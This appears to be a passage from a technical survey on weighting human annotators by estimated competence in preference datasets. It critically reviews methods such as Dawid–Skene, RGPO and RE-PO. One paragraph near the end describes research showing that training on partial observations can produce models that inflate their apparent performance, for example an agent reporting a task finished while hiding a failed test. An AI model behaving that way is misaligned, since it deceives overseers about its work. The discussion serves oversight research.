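More data would make the 59% estimate more precise without raising it. An annotator who used the injury standard but chose the wrong label at random 41% of the time would get the same score.

Weighting can even leave the smaller group with less influence than a majority vote does. Suppose the developer keeps these weights and collects three votes per response from a larger pool with the same 70–30 mix. If no annotator makes a mistake, the dignity standard prevails in a majority vote on a disputed response when at least two of the three annotators hold it, which happens 22% of the time. With the weights, it prevails only when all three hold it, which happens 2.7% of the time.

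### The same group under a consensus filter

A unanimity rule would remove almost every disputed response. This favours neither standard, but a model trained on the remaining labels would learn only from cases where both standards lead to the same label.

A filter that removes annotators is harsher on the smaller group. If the developer requires 70% agreement with the majority, the filter removes all three people who hold the dignity standard, and the remaining data shows no sign of a second standard. Average agreement between pairs of annotators rises from 75% to 90.5%, so the dataset looks cleaner.

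The rater model at least keeps the votes, so a developer can return to them and look for a second standard. A developer who uses the competence scores to exclude annotators loses this advantage. *Balancing Quality and Variation* reports that some studies have used MACE this way.

A looser filter can remove careless workers while keeping consistent dissenters. *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026) reports that some prolific workers were labeling political posts without reading them. The researchers removed labels from anyone who matched the majority of the other seven annotators less than 25% of the time. The dignity group would pass that test and the researchers' later requirement of 50% agreement, but a group that disagreed with the majority on more than half of the posts would fail the second.

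### Dawid–Skene on real safety ratings

Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, fitted the Dawid–Skene model to DICES, a pair of datasets in which large groups rated content as safe or unsafe. In one dataset, 104 to 123 people rated each item, and the model assigned over 99% probability to one label for 98% of items. Across both datasets, the model's confusion matrices implied that annotators recognized 78–83% of unsafe items but only 50–61% of safe ones.

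Kohli concludes that the model counts legitimate disagreement as incompetence. But careless annotators who lean towards "unsafe" could produce the same matrices, so the estimates alone don't show that the disagreement was legitimate.

Kohli also compared the model's labels with how the full pool had split. With ten votes per item, the distance from the full split was 0.107 for Dawid–Skene and 0.014 for the plain vote shares, where zero means identical. Kohli acknowledges that this comparison penalizes the model for producing a single answer, which is what it is designed to do. The comparison matters only if the developer wants to know the split itself.

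### Evidence, extension and authority

Whether a low score is fair depends on why the developer wanted the label. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators. They can provide evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. They can extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide. Or they can exercise authority of their own, making decisions that the designers have agreed to respect.

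These roles have different implications for competence weighting:

| Role of the label | Example | Is competence weighting justified? |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence about a fact | Is this medication dose correct? | Yes |
| Evidence about a community's views | Do people find this word offensive? | Only if annotators predict what others think |
| Extension of the designers' judgment | Should the model sound excited or neutral? | Yes, measured against the designers' own answers |
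| Annotators' own authority | Should the model take sides in a political controversy? | No |

When the labels concern facts, the earlier case for weighting still applies, as does the problem of shared errors. When they are meant to reflect the designers' judgment, competence means applying the designers' policy, and agreement among annotators is a poor guide to that. If the designers in the example had meant the dignity standard, the seven people with 95% scores would be the ones misapplying it. Gold items labeled by the designers would reveal this. According to Coyne, OpenAI researchers working on InstructGPT said openly that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and used 75% agreement with their own labels as a soft cut-off for choosing annotators.

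If the aim is to learn what a community thinks, unusual answers are part of the result. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a dataset in which 3,603 people in five countries gave their own opinions instead of applying a rubric. A participant could make an error by misreporting an opinion or clicking carelessly, but not by holding an unpopular opinion. A developer may still reweight groups to match the population, because this corrects the makeup of the sample without judging whether anyone's opinion is right.

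Authority is the hardest role for annotators to claim. Coyne argues that they acquire it only if they are a random or representative selection of the public and the designers consent to their having it. Most preference datasets don't meet these conditions. But lacking authority doesn't make an annotator incompetent, so it isn't a reason to give that annotator a low weight.

A single form can give annotators several roles. "Could this response help someone injure people?" is largely a factual question, "Does it demean anyone?" depends on social standards, and "Should the model be allowed to write it?" depends on policy. Coyne recommends handling such qualities separately. A developer who does so can weight votes by competence on the first question without applying the same weights to the others.

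Disagreements of value persist even when the annotators are experts. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) attributes the disagreement it found among mental health experts to differences in their frameworks and norms.

### Careless and mistaken dissent

Not every dissenting vote on a value-laden item reflects a considered view. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that annotators' responses often express no genuine preference, and that methods for representing diverse values don't apply to those cases. The workers who labeled posts about Brexit without reading them had no minority perspective to preserve. Even an attentive annotator's judgment may change with their state during the work, which *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) distinguishes from a fixed perspective.

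A value judgment can also rest on a factual mistake. An annotator might share everyone else's standard of harm but flag medical advice as harmful because they wrongly believe that a normal dose of a painkiller is lethal.

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) calls disagreement noise when it comes from mistakes or unclear instructions, and signal when the task requires people to draw on their own beliefs and experience. The distinction is useful, but annotators can produce both kinds on the same item. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) warns against discarding all disagreement as error, but concedes that separating the two kinds is still hard in practice.

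Developers can remove some errors without judging anyone's values. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) removes only labels that contradict the definition of a preference pair. If one annotator rates the two responses "good" and "normal" and another rates them "good" and "bad", both annotators rank the responses in the same order, so the paper keeps both sets of ratings and models the difference.

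### Reward models on divided pairs

Keeping every label doesn't guarantee that a reward model will learn where people disagree. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues traced most divided pairs to causes other than error. They trained reward models on either one combined label per pair or every annotator's label, then tested the models on 500 new pairs from each dataset.

One model trained on combined HelpSteer2 ratings scored the two responses in a pair 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed on the better one. The gap was still 1.34 points when annotators strongly preferred opposite responses, and 0.86 points when most annotators had called the pair a tie.

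Training on all the labels made the models less decisive everywhere. On MultiPref pairs where annotators agreed, the Bradley–Terry model's average probability for its preferred response fell from 79% to 67%. But the size of the gap between a model's scores for the two responses didn't show which pairs were divided. A randomly chosen strongly divided pair had a smaller gap than a randomly chosen agreed pair only 44% of the time on MultiPref and 49% on HelpSteer2, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

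The earlier calculation that a 3 to 2 split calls for a gap of only 0.41 points applies to a model fitted to one pair, so it does not conflict with this result. For a new pair, the model has to predict from the text whether people will disagree, and a single score per response cannot represent that prediction separately. Some of the divided pairs were also 3 to 1 splits, which justify a fairly large gap, so the failure to rank divided pairs is stronger evidence than the average gaps.

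Model judges had a similar problem. Zhang and colleagues tested one that picked a winner on 73.8% of the MultiPref pairs where annotators disagreed and 73.1% of those where they agreed. The researchers also examined the 50 prompts they predicted would be most divisive in WildBench, a benchmark scored by a model judge. In 21 of these, the disagreement was over whether to comply or refuse, and the judge always preferred the response that complied.

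### When several responses are acceptable

Requiring annotators to choose between two responses can also create disagreement where there is little. Two annotators who would accept both responses may choose differently, and a competence model will count one of them as wrong.

In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 Malaysian participants and had three of them judge each of 107 prompts on subjects such as religion, language and work. Participants could accept any number of the three responses to each prompt, rather than having to choose one. For example, "1957" and "1963" can both be acceptable dates for Malaysia's independence, because Malaya became independent in 1957 and Malaysia was formed in 1963.

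On 85 prompts (79%), at least two responses were each acceptable to two or more of the three participants. On these prompts, a rule that keeps a single winner would discard a response that most participants had accepted. In 70% of individual judgments, the participant accepted more than one response.

However, the 79% is weak evidence that the participants held distinct cultural standards. They accepted 65% of all responses, and if each had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more majority-supported responses. When all three participants had to accept a response for it to count, 21.5% of prompts had more than one accepted response, compared with about 18% expected by chance.

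Chua and colleagues checked whether people were accepting responses indiscriminately and found almost no correlation (−0.09) between how many responses people accepted and how often they sided with the majority. With only 20 people, this test could easily miss a moderate effect. The written reasons are better evidence, because some participants gave coherent local or practical grounds for accepting a response that would have lost. The study is a good argument for asking whether each response is acceptable before asking which is better.

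### Scoring consistency instead of agreement

In *ARTICLE*, Dutta, Pandita and colleagues (2025) argue that scoring annotators by their distance from the majority can silence minority views. They imagine annotators from two countries at war judging which side is winning. If most of the annotators come from one country, an outlier test will remove those from the other.

Their alternative scores each annotator's self-consistency. They give a language model ten of a person's labels as examples and ask it to predict the rest. If the predictions' F1 score is below a threshold such as 0.45, they remove that person. They then use only the remaining annotators to predict how Democrats, Republicans and independents each judge offensive comments.

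On the larger of two datasets, this method and an agreement-based score from CrowdTruth each kept about 70% of annotators. Self-consistency gave F1 scores about 0.03 higher for all three political groups on that dataset, and 0.10 to 0.17 higher on the smaller one. The methods also flagged largely different people. On the larger dataset, their lists overlapped by 0.35 to 0.40 on a scale where 1 means identical. Two random halves of a pool would score about 0.33.

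These results show that the remaining labels were easier to predict, not that the method preserved minority views. Common opinions may be easier for a language model to predict than rare ones. Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, found this pattern across many datasets, where algorithms that predict individual annotators did better on people who tended to agree with others. A self-consistency score could therefore also penalize dissenters. Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't reliably separate justified disagreement from inconsistency.

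### Separate scales for groups of annotators

A developer can instead let the rater model have more than one latent quantity. Cucco, Fontanella and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Multi-Rater Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT*, sort annotators into clusters and give each item a score on every cluster's own scale:

P(annotator flags an item) = Φ(λ × item's score on the cluster's scale − γ)

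Φ is an S-shaped curve like σ. The threshold γ measures how readily an annotator flags items, and λ measures how closely they follow their cluster's scale. The data determine the number of clusters. In the example with two standards of harm, people with the dignity standard would have a high λ on their own scale instead of a low competence score on someone else's.

Cucco and colleagues asked ten people whether each of 3,000 social media comments on immigration was racist. The model grouped six people into one cluster and four into another, with a correlation of 0.60 between the clusters' scales. The clusters disagreed most about political commentary. Every λ was between 1.20 and 2.25, so all ten people followed their cluster's scale fairly closely, even though they each flagged anywhere from 379 to 1,575 comments.

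The model assumes that every judgment is genuine, so annotators who use the same shortcut could form their own cluster. It also provides no method for choosing which cluster a developer should follow, or for combining them.

Grouping annotators can also help when each has given few labels. Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, clustered annotators by agreement and trained one model per cluster. A vote among these models beat a vote among models of individual annotators on 11 of 15 sentiment, emotion and hate speech datasets. It also beat a single model trained on majority labels on 11 of the 15.

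But Belay and colleagues scored every method against majority labels, so a higher score doesn't mean minority views survived. At least two of the baseline's scores, 23.5 for Nigerian Pidgin and 26.5 for Mozambican Portuguese, are almost exactly what a model would get by always choosing the most common sentiment. Those models had probably failed to learn the task, which exaggerates the benefit of clustering.

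### Predicting individuals or the whole distribution

If a model predicts each annotator's label separately, as Guan and colleagues' did for doctors, developers can wait until after training to choose whose judgment to use. In jury learning, a version Coyne describes, a developer specifies which groups should decide and in what proportions. Jury learning needs enough labels from each person and, judging by Lowmanstone and colleagues' results, is likely to be least accurate for the dissenters it should represent.

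The developer can also predict how the pool would split without modeling individuals. Kohli trained language models on a dataset of sentence pairs, where 100 people had judged how the two sentences in each pair relate. Training on the vote shares instead of the majority label raised the correlation between the model's uncertainty and human disagreement from 0.49 to 0.64, and accuracy stayed about the same. Three annotators per item gave about half of that gain, and 20 to 50 gave nearly all of it.

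Zhang and colleagues applied the same idea to reward models by predicting both an average score and a variance for each response. Given one pair of responses that strongly divided annotators and another on which they agreed, this model ranked the divided pair as more contested 62% of the time on MultiPref, compared with 44–46% for the Bradley–Terry models. It predicted preferences just as accurately as they did. Another version predicted the share of annotators giving each HelpSteer2 rating. It reached 65% on that dataset but was slightly less accurate at predicting preferences.

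A distribution of votes counts careless votes the same as sincere ones. If 10% of annotators click at random, a response that everyone else considers harmless will appear to have 5% opposition. Anyone predicting the distribution therefore still needs to identify careless annotators.

### A test for error and perspective

A developer can investigate a low competence score by checking whether the annotator gives stable answers, whether other dissenters give the same answers, and whether the annotator does well on factual gold items. The table applies these checks to three kinds of annotator who would all score 59% in the earlier example.

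| Check | Different standard of harm | Random errors | Shared misconception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats own answer | 90.5% | 52% | 90.5% |
| Agrees with similar annotators | 90.5% | 52% | 90.5% |
| Correct on related factual gold items | 95% | 59% | 59% |

Repeated items and agreement between annotators identify random errors, but only gold items can distinguish annotators who hold a different standard from those who share a misconception. The gold items must have factual answers, because if the designers write them to reflect their own standard of harm, anyone with a different standard will fail.

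A low competence score may only reflect sparse data, as most scores below 0.4 did in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) describes an annotator who assigned a core emotion to only 184 of 1,677 items. This person's agreement with the others was roughly five times higher when only the items they had labeled were compared, although the others also agreed more with each other on those items.

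*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) illustrates the repeat check. Annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, and later rated some pairs again in reverse order. Every repeated rating was within one point of the original, while ratings by different people were within one point of each other in 78% of comparisons. Annotators were therefore more consistent with themselves than with each other. Agreement between people on overall similarity was low (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.373). The study also included pairs of identical responses, which act as simple gold items.

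Labeling the same text differently a second time doesn't prove that an annotator was careless. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) describes an expert who segmented and labeled three Sumerian myths twice, months apart. Many labels changed, but the two sequences of labels were much the same, shifted by one step. The expert had changed their reading of the text in a systematic way.

Stable dissent doesn't prove that an annotator has a different perspective. In *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), one of five annotators opposed the majority up to 12 times as often as the most conformist one, and these habits were stable across contexts. A developer looking for accidental errors might start with dissent from people who rarely dissent, because it is out of character.

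Agreement among dissenters is more informative, since independent mistakes rarely coincide. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) found that some pairs of annotators consistently agreed or disagreed in one language dataset, which random error would not explain. But checking for agreement works only if the pool contains several people with the same view. The only member of an underrepresented group may have nobody to agree with, so a developer has to rely on that person's answers to repeated and gold items, and on the reasons they give.

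## Training language models on reliability-weighted labels

A developer can use estimates of each annotator's competence to give each preference pair an inferred label, a soft label, or a weight on its loss when training a language model. Papers on training usually call competence "reliability", which means the same thing here.

### Inferred labels, soft labels and weights

In an earlier example, one annotator who is right 95% of the time chose A, four who are right 60% of the time chose B, and A was correct with probability 0.79. With an inferred label, the developer marks A as chosen and trains as usual. With a soft label, the developer divides the pair between the two answers:

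loss = −0.79·ln σ(A's lead) − 0.21·ln σ(−A's lead)

To weight a label, the developer marks A as chosen and multiplies the usual loss by a number such as 0.79. The table shows how strongly each version pushes A's lead up at different points in training.

| Training signal | Lead of 0 | Lead of 1.32 | Lead of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferred label | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Soft label | 0.29 | 0 | −0.16 |
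| Inferred label with a weight of 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.04 |

A weight reduces the pair's influence relative to other pairs, but the model still learns to prefer A by as much as possible. Training on the soft label raises A's lead only to 1.32 points and reduces it if it grows larger. This guards against overconfidence, but, like training on every vote of a 3 to 2 split, it treats doubt about which answer is correct as evidence that the answers are close in quality.

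### How RGPO works

Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), the method in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, uses inferred labels and weights together. After inferring a label (A, B or tie) for each pair with the Dawid–Skene model and dropping the ties, the researchers calculate a weight for each remaining pair:

share = total reliability of annotators who chose A / total reliability of annotators who chose A or B

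agreement = 1 + share·log₂(share) + (1 − share)·log₂(1 − share)

weight = ½·(1 + tanh(agreement/λ))

Agreement is 1 when everyone with a preference chose the same response and 0 when reliability is evenly divided between the two responses. The tanh function rises from 0 towards 1, and λ, which the researchers set to 1, controls how much the weights vary. With four equally reliable annotators, a unanimous pair has a weight of 0.88, a 3 to 1 split 0.59, and a 2 to 2 split 0.50. RGPO multiplies each pair's DPO loss by this weight.

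The weight measures agreement, which can differ greatly from the probability that the label is correct. When Ana and Ben (right 95% of the time) disagree with the three novices (60%), Ana and Ben's label is correct with probability 0.99, but they account for only 51% of the total reliability, so the preference pair gets the minimum weight of 0.50. If the three novices alone judged a preference pair and agreed, their label would be correct with probability 0.77 and the pair would get a weight of 0.88. RGPO can thus choose a minority's correct label but give it less weight in training than a less certain label that nobody disputed. The Dawid–Skene model already calculates the probability that each label is correct, and using that probability as the weight would avoid the problem.

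### RGPO's results

The researchers trained Llama-3-8B on MultiPref's helpfulness labels and compared its answers with those of GPT-4 models on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. The table gives win rates in percent, and the AlpacaEval 2 rates are corrected for length.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3 | 36.9 |
| DPO, every vote equal | 35.6 | 43.7 |
| DPO after confidence filtering | 36.1 | 45.2 |
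| RGPO's weights without its inferred labels | 35.8 | 42.5 |
| RGPO's inferred labels without its weights | 37.5 | 45.4 |
| Full RGPO | 38.3 | 46.6 |

Most of the gain came from the inferred labels. Adding the weights to those labels also helped, but the weights alone barely changed one score and lowered the other.

The researchers repeated the comparison with a second base model (Qwen2.5-7B), a second dataset (HelpSteer2), and two alternatives to DPO (SimPO and IPO). RGPO raised 32 of 36 scores (counting AlpacaEval's uncorrected win rate as well), 15 of them significantly. The four scores that fell were all for Qwen2.5-7B. For example, its Arena-Hard score after DPO on MultiPref dropped from 78.2 to 77.1.

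Some of the largest gains came where ordinary training had made the model much worse. Training Llama on HelpSteer2 with SimPO cut its Arena-Hard score from 36.9 to 6.1. With RGPO, the score was 26.1, far better than with SimPO but still much worse than with no training.

The researchers also varied λ, which makes the weights more equal as it increases. The results cast doubt on whether the weights are useful. The table also includes the ordinary inferred labels, which all count equally, and a version that uses agreement itself as the weight.

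| Setting | Weight of an evenly split pair | Weight of a unanimous pair | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement as the weight | 0 | 1 | 35.5 | – |
| λ = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 36.1 | 44.4 |
| λ = 1 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 38.3 | 46.6 |
| λ = 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 37.7 | 44.3 |
| λ = 2 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 36.9 | 46.2 |
| λ = 2.5 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 36.4 | 45.3 |
| λ = 3 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 39.1 | 45.2 |
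| Equal weights | 1 | 1 | 37.5 | 45.4 |

The weights for λ = 2.5 and λ = 3 never differ by more than 0.03, yet the AlpacaEval scores differ by 2.7 points, about as much as RGPO's whole gain over DPO. The researchers list only one random seed, so some of the gain in any single comparison may be luck. The consistency across 36 scores is better evidence that RGPO helps, but the two settings that discounted disputed pairs most heavily had the lowest AlpacaEval scores in the table.

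#### How much of RGPO is filtering

RGPO removes many more pairs as ties than an equal vote does. On MultiPref it labeled 29% of pairs as ties, compared with 12% for the equal vote, leaving 7,424 pairs instead of 9,177. On HelpSteer2 the share of ties rose from 12% to 32%. Training on MultiPref became 19% faster. The researchers attribute this partly to cleaner data, but the 19% reduction in pairs is enough to explain it.

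A three-label Dawid–Skene model can assign "tie" to any pair on which the votes are scattered, even when one response is better and only a few annotators know which. RGPO can therefore discard correct minority judgments as well as recover them.

RGPO sometimes keeps a pair that a vote could not settle. Two MultiPref annotators preferred one list of ways to keep food warm and two preferred another, and RGPO labeled the first list as preferred. But this pair has no correct answer to check that label against, so the example shows only that weighting annotators by reliability can break a tie.

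The confidence filter in the first table is a weak baseline. MultiPref's annotators had reported how confident they were in each judgment, and the filter removed the 1,712 of 41,844 judgments (4%) marked "not confident" or "random guess". Even so, it achieved about half of RGPO's gain on Arena-Hard. The researchers did not run a fairer test, which would train DPO on the 7,424 pairs with the strongest agreement so that both methods filtered equally.

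HelpSteer2 gives another reason to suspect that filtering explains much of the gain. The dataset has no annotator IDs, so the researchers treated each of six positions in the list of ratings as one annotator, although each position mixes the judgments of many people. They argue that the positions still differ, with estimated reliabilities from 0.48 to 0.70 and larger score gaps in the fourth and fifth positions. However, HelpSteer2 added a fourth and fifth annotator only when the first three disagreed widely, so those positions probably contain mostly disputed responses, and their estimated reliability may reflect the items more than the people. If RGPO raises scores on data that doesn't show who gave which rating, the gain can't come mainly from recognizing competent annotators.

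Both benchmarks also score answers by a judge model's preferences, not by whether they are correct. Zhang and colleagues traced most disagreements in the two training datasets to causes other than error, so a higher win rate after RGPO could mean that the model learned more widely shared preferences.

### RE-PO uses the model in training as a judge

Dawid–Skene needs several votes on each pair. In *RE-PO*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025) remove this requirement by using the language model's own preferences as evidence about each label. They called the method LCPO in an earlier version of the paper.

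Suppose the model in training gives the chosen response a probability p of being better, and the annotator has a reliability of η. The probability that the label is correct is:

w = p·η / (p·η + (1 − p)·(1 − η))

RE-PO uses w as a soft label, so the loss is −w·ln p − (1 − w)·ln(1 − p). It then sets each annotator's reliability to the average w of their labels. These are the two steps of expectation-maximization applied to the CrowdBT formula, with the language model's scores in place of separate scores for each response. In practice, Cao and colleagues update the reliabilities after each small batch, moving each one a tenth of the way towards the new average.

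The table shows the effect for an annotator with a reliability of 0.9. The last two columns give the strength of the push towards the response the annotator chose.

| Model's probability for the chosen response | Probability that the label is correct | Push in DPO | Push in RE-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 97% | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| 50% | 90% | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 20% | 69% | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| 5% | 32% | 0.95 | 0.27 |
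| 1% | 8% | 0.99 | 0.07 |

In DPO, the labels that most contradict the model have the greatest influence on training. RE-PO reduces that influence. Cao and colleagues say that a very low w reverses the direction of training, but by their formula, w is always higher than p when the annotator is right more than half the time, so a low w only weakens the update.

RE-PO seems to find some real labeling mistakes. In one example, the task was to classify a text about a film with a single number. The chosen response gave the right number, then invented and answered many unrelated questions. The rejected response gave the same number with one line of explanation, which followed the instructions more closely. RE-PO estimated a 3.7% probability that the label was correct. Cao and colleagues selected this example, so it doesn't show how often RE-PO is right when it gives a label a low probability.

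#### The recovery theorem

Cao and colleagues prove that RE-PO can find an annotator's true reliability if the language model is perfectly calibrated. For example, when the model gives one response in a pair a 70% chance of being better, that response must be better 70% of the time. Given unlimited data, RE-PO's estimate then approaches the true reliability from any starting value between 0 and 1.

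The proof has two steps. First, if the estimate is right, every w is the true probability that a label is correct. These probabilities average to the annotator's true reliability, so another update changes nothing. Second, the likelihood has only one peak as η varies, so the updates cannot converge to any other value. The exception is a model that assigns each response in every pair a 50% chance of being preferred. Then w always equals η, and the estimate never changes.

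The theorem covers only estimating reliability and assumes a correct model. It does not show that a model trained on faulty labels will become calibrated. The formula for w also assumes that an annotator is equally likely to err on every pair.

To test the theorem, Cao and colleagues treated GPT-4o's labels as correct and added varying amounts of noise to the labels of one or two simulated annotators. RE-PO's estimates closely followed the true reliabilities, even though the small model used in training was only roughly calibrated. The result is encouraging for random errors, but it doesn't cover errors that annotators share with each other or with the model.

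#### When the model confirms its own errors

Suppose a model is always certain which response is better but is wrong about 20% of pairs. The reliability estimates would then measure agreement with the model, so an annotator who is right about every pair would get 80%, and one who shares all the model's mistakes would get 100%.

This can hurt a correct minority. If the model gives Jupiter only a 10% chance of having the shortest day, and every annotator has a reliability of 0.9, RE-PO gives each vote for Jupiter a 50% chance of being correct and each vote for Mercury 99%. RE-PO then lowers its estimate of the reliability of the annotators who chose Jupiter, so their other labels count for less. If the model gave Jupiter a 90% chance, the same calculation would favour the minority.

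Whether the reliability estimates go astray depends on what the model learns first. Cao and colleagues start from capable, instruction-following models and did not see this happen, but they acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could make RE-PO treat incorrect labels as reliable. When RE-PO uses DPO's loss, however, even a knowledgeable model starts by giving each response in a pair a 50% chance of being preferred, because DPO's score measures only how much a response's probability has changed during training. The model's knowledge can make correct patterns easier to learn, but its first updates are driven by the labels, most of which come from the majority.

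*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) presents a related method for training agents on comparisons between sequences of actions. The method multiplies the learned difference in reward between two sequences by a trust value for each annotator, which can be negative for someone who reverses the correct answer. As with the competence models, a second solution fits the data equally well, with the sign of every reward and every trust value reversed. The developer therefore again needs an assumption or some gold items to choose between the two solutions.

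#### RE-PO's gains

The datasets in Cao and colleagues' main experiments did not record who gave each label, so the researchers assumed that one "virtual annotator" had supplied them all. They argue that a pool of annotators can be represented by its average reliability. This simplification is workable for a noise-tolerant loss, but it removes the differences between people that a rater model is meant to find. With a single reliability, any difference in how much two labels are trusted comes from the language model.

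The table shows length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 scores for four training methods. Label smoothing is a simple alternative that uses soft labels with the same assumed chance that the label is wrong for every pair.

| Training method | Mistral-7B: standard | Mistral-7B: smoothing | Mistral-7B: RE-PO | Llama-3-8B: standard | Llama-3-8B: smoothing | Llama-3-8B: RE-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 28.5 | 29.7 | 35.5 | 40.8 | 41.3 | 44.1 |
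| IPO | 30.8 | 29.7 | 32.9 | 43.6 | 40.3 | 48.3 |
| SimPO | 28.3 | 26.5 | 30.4 | 44.5 | 48.1 | 46.9 |
| CPO | 26.3 | 28.5 | 27.6 | 35.9 | 35.3 | 40.1 |

RE-PO beat standard training in all eight comparisons, by 1.3 to 7.0 points, but label smoothing beat RE-PO in two of them. The largest gain is probably overstated because it came from an initial reliability of 0.9, the best of four values that the researchers tested on the same benchmark. With the other three values, the gain was 2.4 to 2.9 points. Changing how quickly the reliabilities update also reduced the gain, to between 1.6 and 4.9 points.

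A further experiment used MultiPref and estimated a separate reliability for each of its 227 annotators. RE-PO raised DPO's score from 36.7 to 41.1 for Llama and from 28.8 to 31.8 for Mistral. The gains were similar with a different judge model, so they are less likely to reflect one judge's biases.

These are real annotators, but the experiment doesn't show that knowing their identities helped. Testing that would require another run on MultiPref with one reliability shared by all annotators. The gain on MultiPref was larger than in the table's DPO results for Llama (4.4 points against 3.3) but smaller for Mistral (3.0 against 7.0), so separate reliabilities had no obvious advantage.

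Estimated reliability also depends on the model used. MultiPref's annotators averaged 0.65 under RGPO, while most scored close to 1 under RE-PO, with a tail of lower values. One reason is that RGPO also requires annotators to recognize ties. Another is that RE-PO evaluates each label separately and allows for some disagreement when responses are close, so two people can choose opposite responses and both still be rated highly reliable. The annotators in the tail may be noisy, as Cao and colleagues believe, but someone with consistent and unusual preferences would also receive a low score.

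Like RGPO's tests, these measure only a judge model's preferences. Cao and colleagues gave each method the same training data, and their comparison included two other noise-tolerant losses but no consensus filter.

### Reliability that varies by item

In both methods, an annotator's reliability can vary between pairs only through the pair's estimated quality. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) uses a formula like that of Xie and colleagues, which multiplies the difference in quality by the annotator's ability, so annotators make most of their errors on pairs of similar quality. The paper therefore argues for comparing responses to different prompts, because such responses tend to differ more in quality. Like GLAD, the formula can describe questions that are hard, but not questions that mislead annotators.

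#### What annotators can know

A developer could do more with a forecast of when annotators will be misled. Suppose the developer expects people to be right only 40% of the time on questions like which planet has the shortest day. Each vote for Mercury then multiplies the odds in favour of Jupiter by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each vote for Jupiter divides them by 1.5. A 3 to 2 vote for Mercury gives Jupiter a 60% chance of being correct. The developer can therefore favour the minority answer based on knowledge of the question, even with no information about the individual annotators.

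*Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* adjusts the Bradley–Terry model to account for how well an annotator's feedback should match their true preferences, given their knowledge and judgment. In a setting where annotators were likely to be unreliable, the resulting preference models gave more weight to factual accuracy than existing methods did. This result is closer to a measure of correctness than a win rate is, although a model that gives more weight to accuracy can still misidentify which answer is accurate.

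Some errors occur because annotators see only part of what happened. An agent might report that a task is finished and leave out a failed test. If all five annotators read only the report, they will all approve it, and estimating their individual reliability won't help. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) prove in *When Your AIs Deceive You* that, under certain conditions, training on such partial observations is guaranteed to produce models that make their performance look better than it is, put unnecessary effort into making an impression, or both.

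Annotators' approval would be easier to interpret if the developer knew what they believed about the hidden part. *Modeling Human Beliefs About AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* develops this idea and identifies when the feedback still fits more than one set of values. Because an exact model of people's beliefs is hard to obtain, the paper also proposes a looser requirement, called belief model covering. With either approach, the developer would have to predict what people know instead of estimating their competence, and would still have to check those predictions against evidence other than the votes.

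#### Flipping probabilities that depend on the pair

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, estimate when labels are wrong from features of the pair. Their method, flipping-aware DPO (FA-DPO), assumes that an annotator first forms the right preference and that something, such as a distraction, may then reverse the label with probability ε:

P(observed label) = (1 − ε)·p + ε·(1 − p)

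This is RE-PO's formula with ε in place of 1 − η, but ε varies between pairs instead of between annotators. At ε = 0.5 the pair has no effect on training, and above 0.5 the model learns the opposite of the label. A logistic regression predicts ε from the lengths of the two responses, the probabilities the language model assigns to them, and their DPO scores. Xu and colleagues alternate between updating this regression and training the language model. They prove that with an accurate ε and unlimited data, training on the flipped labels gives the same result as training on clean ones.

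To test the method, they added errors to the dataset using a random rule based on the same kinds of features. They flipped every label for which the rule gave a probability above 0.8, and adjusted the rule to flip between 10% and 40% of the dataset. They did not give FA-DPO the rule, and in these tests it could use only the lengths. The table shows results for a small model, Pythia-1B. Accuracy is the share of test pairs on which the trained model agrees with the unflipped label, and the win rate is how often a judge model prefers the trained model's responses to those of the model before preference training.

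| Dataset | Labels flipped | DPO accuracy | FA-DPO accuracy | DPO win rate | FA-DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 0% | 68.2% | 73.1% | 67.0% | 66.9% |
| UltraFeedback | 40% | 51.9% | 70.8% | 64.4% | 69.8% |
| HH_Golden | 0% | 98.9% | 99.6% | 87.0% | 88.7% |
| HH_Golden | 10% | 93.5% | 99.2% | 34.1% | 88.9% |
| HH_Golden | 40% | 58.6% | 98.8% | 26.9% | 78.6% |

FA-DPO's accuracy barely fell when 40% of the labels were reversed. These errors were systematic, since every label in the affected groups of pairs was wrong. The method did not depend on one group of annotators being more competent than another. It works because the model learns what good responses look like from the other pairs, which makes the reversed groups stand out. Systematic errors can therefore be corrected without gold items if they are concentrated in pairs with a recognizable feature and the remaining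 labels are sound.

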